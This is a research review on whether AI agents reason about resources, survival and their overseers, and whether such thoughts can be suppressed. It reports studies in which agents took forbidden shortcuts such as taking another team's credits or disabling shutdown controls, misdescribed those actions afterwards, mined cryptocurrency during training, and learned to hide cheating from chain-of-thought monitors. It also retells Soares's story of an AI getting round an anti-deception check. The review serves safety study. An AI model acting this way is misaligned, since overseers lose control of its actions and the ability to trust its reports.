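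No agent asked for more capabilities, tried to persist beyond its session, or complained about its tools or its interrupted existence, though some touched on related subjects. The Gemini agent asked the operator about its environment and learned to distinguish the information it worked with from the hardware it ran on. An Opus agent asked what would count as winning in its exchanges with the operator, who answered that the game could not be infinite because the operator was mortal. The agent concluded that it could never get wasted cycles back. It did not ask for more cycles, as an agent that wanted to keep running might have, but decided that an ending could give its existence more meaning.

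Eighteen runs are too few to rule out an occasional interest in resources. If one run in ten normally included a request for more capabilities, 18 independent runs would have a 15 per cent chance of containing none. Three runs of one model also tend to resemble each other, so these 18 runs provide less evidence than 18 independent runs would.

The agents had little reason to make such requests. The prompt invited them to explore, and the software already gave them a memory and restarted them after every cycle. More computing power would have helped little because they could hardly act on anything outside the conversation. Most importantly, they began without a goal, and the argument from usefulness applies to agents that have one.

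The o3 agent with the ant project is the best test, because it had given itself a goal. It could not run its program, so it looked for bugs by imagining what the code would do. It could have asked a person for the ability to run code, which would have helped, but it didn't.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten mostly small or older models folders of realistic public-service records, such as budget proposals and hospital staffing tables, and tools for writing files and running restricted code. In 1,800 runs, the prompt set no task. The agents almost always read the records, but in 80.3 per cent of runs they wrote nothing before they ran out of turns or time. In about a third of runs, the agent said it needed an instruction.

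Kozachek and Srivastava did not count resource-seeking or self-preservation separately. Their nearest category is testing the limits of the environment, which made up 0.7 per cent of all turns and was mostly reasoning about code libraries that the sandbox blocked. Agents did this in 0.34 turns per run when they had records to read and 0.87 in a nearly empty sandbox. These models mostly thought about their immediate surroundings, though more capable ones might do more with the same freedom.

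An agent's environment can also make survival an immediate concern. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) describes Masumori's earlier experiment with Ikegami, in which language-model agents lived in a simple simulated world with limited resources, where running out of them was one of the main things that could happen to an agent. When resources were scarce, the agents could put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors.

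### Office work with a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents that had both a goal and something to gain. The agents work in simulated offices with policy documents, logs and command-line tools. Each of their seven jobs has an official procedure and a useful shortcut that normally breaks the rules. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, so the agent has to find it in the workspace.

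| Job | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | Take credits from another team |
| Submit a training job before a deadline | Submit it from a more privileged account |
| Get a ledger report through an audit | Move funds into a restricted reserve |
| Save a training run before a cost control ends it | Disable the cost or shutdown controls |
| Finish an analysis before the computer is retired | Tamper with the controls that shut it down |
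| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |
| Install new software in stages during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |

Ten models did each job three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs in all. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, each taking it in about 17 per cent of its runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

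The budget job, the software installation and the retiring computer produced 73 of the 86 cases. The other four jobs produced only 13 in 960 runs, even though some of them let an agent get its job onto scarce processors or leave notes for its later sessions. If the models had a general drive to gather resources or preserve themselves, the cases would probably be spread more evenly.

In the baseline condition, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure was open. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Making the rules vague raised it by 4.8 points, and permitting the shortcut raised it by 6.2. When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless for the job lowered the rate by 7.6 points. Telling agents that the job was critical had no comparable effect.

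These differences also allow a rough estimate of how often agents broke a clear rule when they didn't need to. Each condition had 210 runs, so the published figures imply that only three to six of the 86 cases came from the baseline, a rate of 1.4 to 2.9 per cent. At least 36 came from the condition with a blocked procedure, and at least 16 from the condition in which the shortcut was both useful and allowed, so taking it broke no rule. The overall rate of 5.1 per cent is therefore an average across very different situations.

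Agents usually tried the official procedure first and took the shortcut only when that failed. In one budget run, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cut its own team's services to the permitted minimum and was still 500 credits short. It then took the credits from another team and reported that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reached the same point, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The tendency to take shortcuts only after the procedure failed fits the idea that cues trigger instrumental thinking, since a blocked procedure is an obvious cue.

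GPT-5.5 also explained that it had not transferred credits between teams because that required approval, so it had evidently thought about the other team's credits and decided not to take them. Models probably considered the shortcuts more often than they took them, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could not count how often, because they scored only what agents did and much of the models' reasoning was encrypted.

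They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Agents that took shortcuts sometimes misdescribed them afterwards, for example by calling an unapproved transfer approved, but rarely hid the actions themselves. A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs that produced most cases. When the official procedure was blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report obstacles. If the models had a strong independent interest in resources, these changes should have had less effect.

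Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their jobs partly in response to earlier experiments in which models working on simple maths tasks often sabotaged the mechanism that would switch them off. A later analysis attributed much of that behaviour to unclear instructions. A model told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown may disable the shutdown because it interprets finishing as the priority, even if it has no goal of surviving.

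### Whether reinforcement learning makes models more power-seeking

Reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about resources and survival because it rewards models for reaching goals. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) raises this possibility and introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios that cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving.

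*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these scenarios to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on maths, code and other tasks whose answers a program could check. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the behaviour in question.

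| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rate that rises early in reinforcement learning and then declines. The decline is better supported than the rise. With only 76 scenarios, the second and third rows differ by six responses, and the rate moved up and down by several points between nearby checkpoints. Most of the increase happened before reinforcement learning began. The rate for a larger version of the model also fell, from 35.5 per cent before the last two stages to 22.4 per cent at the end.

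Even the decline was measured only roughly. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on about 69 per cent of responses on average, and on only 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also capped every response at 1,024 tokens. If the model learned to reason at greater length, as often happens in this kind of training, the cap may have cut off more of its later responses before they reached a plan.

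These scenarios don't measure unprompted thought. One casts the model as the organiser of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt and asks for its plans, including any steps that people might not notice immediately. A model that suggests something underhand is mostly responding to the way the question is put. Wording can greatly change the results of such tests. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), models trained for longer reasoning gave underhand answers somewhat more often than ordinary versions of the same size, but changing a short instruction in the prompt changed one model's rate by 79 percentage points.

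### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

A striking report of unrequested resource use comes from the training of ROME, a model built to carry out long programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), its technical report, describes how a firewall at the cloud company Alibaba flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attack. But the alerts returned at irregular intervals over several runs, and when the developers compared the times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

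According to the developers, the agent had mined cryptocurrency on some of the processors meant for its training. In another case, it had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company's network. No one had prompted it to do either, and its tasks did not require it to. The developers then wrote safety examples and used them in later training.

In their account of the incident, the developers quote none of the agent's reasoning and don't say how many episodes were involved. They call the actions "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning, which explains little about why the agent took them. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the agent apparently decided that more computing power and money would help with its tasks, but the developers' account contains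 no evidence of such a decision.

The explanation is also odd because mining uses processor time, which would leave the agent with less computing power for its tasks unless it planned to buy more with the proceeds. The developers had trained ROME on code from about a million public repositories, and it could have reproduced commands from that code without any plan. It could also have started mining unintentionally by running someone else's software. Its chain of thought from those episodes, if one exists, might show why it mined.

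The developers' claim that the agent's actions caused the traffic deserves some weight because they had both the firewall alerts and the training records, but it is still their own account. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that neither the developers nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The ROME case is good evidence that an agent in training can take resources nobody offered it, but not that the agent had thought about how useful they would be.

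### Why graders might come up more often than resources

One simple explanation for the difference is training. Reinforcement learning scores every episode, so a good guess about the grader can nearly always help. Thinking about getting more processors can help only if the task allows the model to get them and they improve the result, which is seldom true of a maths problem or a bug in a short program. Alparslan and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding OLMo for correct answers in maths and code gives it little direct incentive to gather resources or resist shutdown.

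The two training runs that researchers have followed most closely fit this explanation. In the metagaming study, o3 reasoned more about graders as its capability training went on, while OLMo gave instrumental responses less often by the end of similar training. But the o3 study counted subjects the model raised by itself, while the OLMo study scored answers to leading questions, and the models came from different developers. A fair comparison would count reasoning about graders and instrumental reasoning in the same chains of thought.

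A lack of reward doesn't fully explain OLMo's decline either. If instrumental thoughts had no effect on the score, training should on average have left them about as common as before. They fell by half, so they must have lowered the score, or training must have changed something else that affected them, such as response length or style.

Usefulness alone could explain why models think more about graders than about resources. Most tests are short and provide all the computing power the models need, so an ideal planner would also think more about the grader. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took shortcuts mainly when they needed them, which fits this explanation well. It also fits an explanation based on training, because a model rewarded for finishing jobs would learn to look for another way when the first one fails.

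Safety training further complicates the comparison. The agents in Szeider's study and in *Instrumental Choices* ran on finished models, which developers usually train not to take what isn't theirs. The o3 checkpoints that reasoned so much about graders had not yet had safety training, and ROME mined cryptocurrency before its developers wrote their safety examples. Finished models may therefore show little interest in resources partly because training removed that interest or taught them not to act on it.

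The data are consistent with the explanation from training, but they don't establish it. ROME fits it less well, because nothing in the developers' account suggests that mining raised its score, though training could still have reinforced the mining by accident. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents seized access to other systems largely to learn about their scorer, so an interest in graders can lead to an interest in resources.

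An experiment could test whether models bring up computing time because of habits from training or because more time would be useful for the current task. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, letting only one raise its score by asking for more computing time. They would then give both copies new tasks in which extra time was available but useless. If habits from training are responsible, the copy that had gained from asking should still bring up computing time more often.

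## Whether an agent's thinking can be kept off certain subjects

If an agent's thoughts about resources and overseers are a risk, its developers could try to stop it having them. The result would also test the argument from usefulness. If developers could easily stop a capable agent from thinking about a useful subject, usefulness would have less influence on what agents think about than the argument assumes.

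### Reasoning only within the task

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), Yudkowsky challenged readers to list the principles they would build into a powerful AI meant to do one task without destroying the world. He published his own list in an online novel, as the work of engineers in a fictional world called dath ilan, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints it. The engineers think building such an AI is unwise, but want the theory ready in case they ever have to build one quickly.

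One principle, "domaining", is that the AI should learn only what its task requires and do most of its searching within one field at a time. While it designs a part for a molecular machine, for example, it should not reason about its operators. Yudkowsky's reason is that many of the dangers come from reasoning across fields. Another principle is to list the subjects the AI may think about rather than the ones it may not, since a list of forbidden subjects will have gaps.

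An ideal planner would think about its operators instead of its field whenever doing so was more useful for its goal. Domaining, or confining an agent's thinking to one field, therefore requires an agent that doesn't pursue some of its most useful lines of thought.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's challenge proposed a similar principle called locality. The AI would avoid affecting, reasoning about or optimising anything outside a limited region of space and time, and that region would exclude the user, other people and the AI's own hardware. The commenter pointed out that these restrictions can conflict, because an AI can't avoid accidental effects outside the region without reasoning about what is there. The commenter suggested choosing tasks where the conflict doesn't arise, and having the AI stop with an informative error when it does. The commenter expected a system built this way to do nothing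 directly useful at first.

Another commenter proposes letting the AI model people but filtering its plans. The system would evaluate each plan twice, the second time replacing the predicted actions of people with random noise. If the plan then failed, it probably depended on manipulating someone, and the system would discard it. But a plan to ask the user a question and act on the answer would also fail, so the filter would remove a lot of ordinary cooperation too.

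### An AI that does not model minds

Yudkowsky's list also includes "behaviorism", the principle that the AI should not model other minds in accurate detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* treats this as a separate design. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited orders. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, from a time when, according to Arbital, scientists gained little prestige by discussing people's inner mental lives.

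Such an AI could understand materials and machines very well but would have only crude models of people, drawn from an approved class. This would leave it poorly equipped to manipulate its programmers. It would also be less able to improve itself, and would not simulate people in enough detail for them to have experiences. Arbital describes this as one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer while leaving it able to do something very important.

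A ban on modelling people would be hard to enforce. The system would have to detect every attempt to model a person or anything that people partly affect, which includes most of what happens in a laboratory or an office. People could approve each new subject by hand, but in Arbital's example the AI tries to open a new area of human modelling once a second, which would mean 86,400 requests a day.

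One reader of the Arbital page doubted that the idea was worth much attention. The reader wrote that it would be shocking if developers accepted such a large loss of performance for safety. They also found it hard to imagine an AI that was safe until it began thinking about people, because such a system would have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause harm in some other way.

### What an assistant would lose

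Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made a more moderate case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Much safety research relies on the AI learning what people want from what they say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant gave reasons for caution about this and asked researchers to put more effort into designs that work without models of people, alongside designs that need them. They acknowledged that avoiding such models seems difficult.

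Garrabrant later discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah. The main argument for it was that an AI that has never learned much about people is a long way from being able to, for example, trick them into launching nuclear weapons. The main argument against it was that people could no longer safely oversee the AI's thinking, because an AI that has to satisfy human overseers will tend to learn about them.

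An assistant would lose even more if it could not think about people. Someone who asks for help with a letter of complaint wants the assistant to predict how the recipient will react, and a programming agent has to guess what its user meant by a vague request. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* describes the limits of an AI that is a tool in the way a screwdriver is. Its user has to work out what they want and break the problem into parts the tool can handle, so they could not ask it to solve a problem they were confused about.

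Language models are also poorly suited to this kind of restriction because their training on human writing teaches them about people from the beginning. Developers can try to limit how a finished model uses that knowledge, but the model already has it.

An agent loses the most from the restriction in the cases where the restriction matters most. In the earlier example of an agent whose overseer stopped one plan in five, thinking about the overseer was worth 5.9 more than thinking about a detail of the task. An agent that may think only about the task loses that 5.9, and would gain it back by finding a way round the restriction.

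### How a forbidden thought can return in another form

In 2023 Soares told a story about how an agent might find such a way without looking for it. An AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and sends instructions for experiments to a human-run laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, which has given it an internal mechanism that shuts down deceptive thoughts and whatever tends to lead to them, including any thought about the operators reviewing its instructions.

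The AI has prepared an unusually long set of instructions. It checks them by drastically simplifying the plan and looking for flaws in the simple version, a method that has recently worked well. It finds that longer instructions have led to longer delays at the laboratory, and that the delays grow faster than the length of the instructions. If this pattern continues, there is more than a 1 per cent chance that this set will tie up the laboratory for 200 years.

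The delays occur because people read long instructions carefully before deciding whether to carry them out. The AI can't think about that, but it can investigate the delays as an obstacle. It finds that unfamiliar instructions also cause delays, and that the delays are related to the kinds of questions the operators asked that day. Its thoughts then begin to break off because they are too close to the forbidden subject.

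Another part of the AI monitors its reasoning and treats the interruption as a fault. It restarts the line of thought, which breaks off again. It then tries a standard remedy for being stuck and translates the problem into a different form, a network of points and weighted connections like those it uses for strategy games and for routing data. Some points stand for operators, and the weights stand for how carefully each operator tends to check. A search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday, send a dozen or so small requests, and then send the long one.

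The mechanism against deception doesn't react when the AI translates a problem into another form, because it has never had to work on problems in that form. Making it react to them might damage the AI's ability to play games or route data. When the AI translates the solution back, it finds that it already knew everything it needed, and it starts to investigate why it couldn't think of the answer directly.

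Soares calls the story implausibly detailed and doesn't expect real systems to think like this. He claims that any set of mental tools good enough for hard engineering can combine in ways its developers did not foresee. None of the steps in the story was deceptive by itself. They led to deception because misleading the operators would have helped with the task, and the AI was good at discovering what would help. Training had removed the AI's most direct way of noticing this, but it had not changed the fact that deception would help.

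He also concludes that a young system's good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it will behave later. The system may be easy to keep honest because it has only simple ways of arriving at a deception. It can develop powerful methods gradually on harmless problems and only then apply one of them to deception.

The story assumes an agent that notices when it is stuck and keeps trying new methods until one works. Existing models do this unevenly. In the exam experiments they mostly worked through the questions in order, but the late o3 checkpoint decoded an obscurely written hint about reward, so changing the form in which a subject appears doesn't always keep a model from recognizing it.

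### Removing the reason for the thought

Soares sees two ways to solve the problem. Developers could make sure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that exploits the usefulness of deception. He thinks this would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's mind than anyone's current plans provide. Or they could make it false that deception is useful, so that whenever the AI considered whether to deceive its operators, the right answer would be no.

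The second approach fits the theory of the value of computation better, because it lowers the value of the thought instead of forbidding it. In the story, withholding information from the AI causes part of the trouble. Its developers kept rejected instructions out of its memory to prevent it from learning to resist interruption, so it had no way of knowing that a rejection was harmless. If it had known that people read long instructions and sometimes decline them, it would have had no reason to fear a 200-year delay. It might still have wanted to avoid review, but it would have had much less to gain.

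Some evidence suggests that making deception useless works on a small scale. In the simulated office jobs, two Gemini models took far fewer forbidden shortcuts once they had an approved way to report obstacles. Doing this in every situation a capable agent might meet is much harder, because the agent's goals would have to agree with its overseers' wishes almost everywhere.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* supports Soares's argument with an example of simulated organisms that had no thoughts to forbid. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms he was studying from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his program measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment and resume outside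 it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so some passed the test.

The organisms couldn't think, so no monitor could have caught them planning to deceive him. Selection had produced the deception, and reinforcement learning is also a form of selection. If it rewards results that depend on misleading someone and penalises only thoughts about doing so, it can produce a model that misleads people without thinking about it.

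Ofria eventually tracked each line of organisms as it ran and removed any that copied faster than its ancestors. One commenter on the post stresses that this applied the penalty in the environment where the organisms lived, so they had nothing to gain by behaving differently in a test. The post expresses doubt that waiting for bad behaviour and then stopping it would be safe with a very capable AI. It recommends finding the model's goals inside the network and shaping them until they include not deceiving people. The model would then use its own abilities to notice when someone was being misled. Another commenter remarks that anyone who could do that would have solved the whole problem and wouldn't need to worry about deception in particular.

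### Whether an AI could come to endorse the restriction

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought that the AI in Soares's story was bound to fail because it used its intelligence for only one of the two things its developers wanted. It wanted to solve the engineering problem, but its honesty was only a set of reflexes. If it had an equally strong desire to be honest, and still approved of that desire on reflection, it would search for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and be pleased to find and remove them.

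Byrnes used the example of a hot stove to explain how such a desire might form. After someone burns a hand, the thought of touching the stove becomes unpleasant. So does the thought of *wanting* to touch it, because wanting to touch it makes touching it more likely. The person now has a desire about their own desires. In the same way, an AI that training had penalised for deceiving people might come to want not to be deceptive. Byrnes answered "Maybe, maybe not, I dunno" to the question of whether this would happen.

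A commenter replied that deception is much less clearly defined than touching a stove. A developer can penalise only the simple signs of it that training can detect, so the AI would acquire a collection of flinches. To turn these into a principle, it would first have to investigate what they had in common, much as the AI in the story began to do. By then it would already be pursuing its engineering goal and would be more likely to see the flinches as obstacles than as clues to what it should value.

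Byrnes saw no reason why the engineering goal should always win, since each desire gets in the way of the other. He gave a small mathematical example of an agent that wants two things, *A* and *B*, and has the utility function

U = log A + log B

Suppose the agent has ten hours to divide, and each hour produces one unit of whichever of the two it works on. An even split gives a utility of log 25, or about 3.2, while nine hours on one and one on the other give log 9, or about 2.2. Utility falls without limit as either amount approaches zero, so this agent would never choose to give up one of its desires, however much it reflected. The example shows that a stable balance is possible, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

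In the same exchange, Byrnes conceded that penalties may be worse than rewards at producing a desire the AI endorses. An AI that finds deception unpleasant to think about would also find it unpleasant to check whether a plan might be deceptive. He compared this to people who dislike being wrong and so avoid looking for their own mistakes. Training an AI to avoid a subject could therefore discourage thinking it needs to behave well. Byrnes suggested that an AI might learn to recognise such cases and think about them anyway, or that developers could reward honest conduct instead of penalising deception.

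Others asked why honesty should be so hard to teach when models have learned to write poetry, which nobody can define precisely either. The commenter who had objected to the stove example answered that a slightly odd idea of poetry does no harm, but a slightly wrong idea of deception matters much more because a capable system may act on exactly the cases it gets wrong.

Another commenter found an AI with values it endorses more frightening than one with reflexes, because the first might respond to being told it wasn't helpful by saying that it had considered the matter and disagreed. Byrnes accepted this, and said the concern applies to any desire an AI endorses unless the desire includes accepting correction.

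A related suggestion was to make the AI avoid both deceptive plans and any search for ways round that restriction. Its author imagined a business whose staff believe in following rules. Someone there proposes turning a forbidden plan into an abstract search problem and hiring contractors to carry out whatever solution is found, and a colleague objects that this is just a way of breaking the rules. An AI with the same attitude would have recognised the network in Soares's story as a way round its restriction on deception. Critics replied that the check would have to be as intelligent as the rest of the system and improve along with it, which makes it about as hard to build as an AI with good values.

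If Byrnes is right about what honesty requires, an honest agent has to consider what its overseers know and what they are likely to misunderstand, often unprompted. Its chain of thought might mention them more often than that of an agent that had only learned to avoid certain thoughts.

### Training a model not to scheme

In the closest experiment to what these commenters were debating, Schoen and colleagues in 2025 trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of rules against covert action before they acted. Covert action meant deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. On a broad range of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

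However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the training only taught o3 to recognise tests, and o3 never acted covertly when it recognised one, it would have had to recognise at least 97 per cent of them to bring the rate down from 13 to 0.4 per cent. If it recognised half, the rate in the others would be 0.8 per cent, still far below 13.

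That calculation covers only the kinds of situation in the tests, whereas Soares's warning is about methods that a more capable model might later use for the first time. The training also did not aim to keep the models from thinking about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya later measured metagaming before and after o3's safety training and found that it fell on one test and more than doubled on another.

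### Penalising what a model writes

Developers could also have a monitor read the chain of thought during training and lower the model's score whenever a forbidden subject comes up. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks. The model learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its chain of thought, but much of the cheating continued.

A commenter on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* had described the general problem three years earlier. Suppose people inspect an AI's thoughts and rate what they see. If the AI takes a small step towards hiding a bad thought and fails, it gets a worse rating than if it had hidden nothing, but a step large enough to hide the thought successfully may earn it the best rating of all.

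Suppose honest work on a difficult task earns an average reward of 0.4, successful cheating earns 1, and a monitor subtracts 0.8 if the model writes about cheating. Cheating openly then earns 0.2, less than honest work, but cheating without writing about it still earns 1. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because it applies only when the model writes about cheating.

The penalty would work if the model couldn't cheat without writing down its reasoning. If attempts to cheat without written reasoning succeed with probability *q* and otherwise earn nothing, honest work is better when *q* is below 0.4. *q* may be that low for a complicated deception that takes pages of planning, but probably isn't for a simple trick such as editing a test file. As models become able to do more reasoning within the network, *q* rises and the penalty prevents less cheating.

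For this reason, some developers avoid scoring the chain of thought. OpenAI tries not to score it, according to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents wrote about them openly. Training can still make thoughts about the grader more common when the text is unscored, but people reading the text have a better chance of seeing them.
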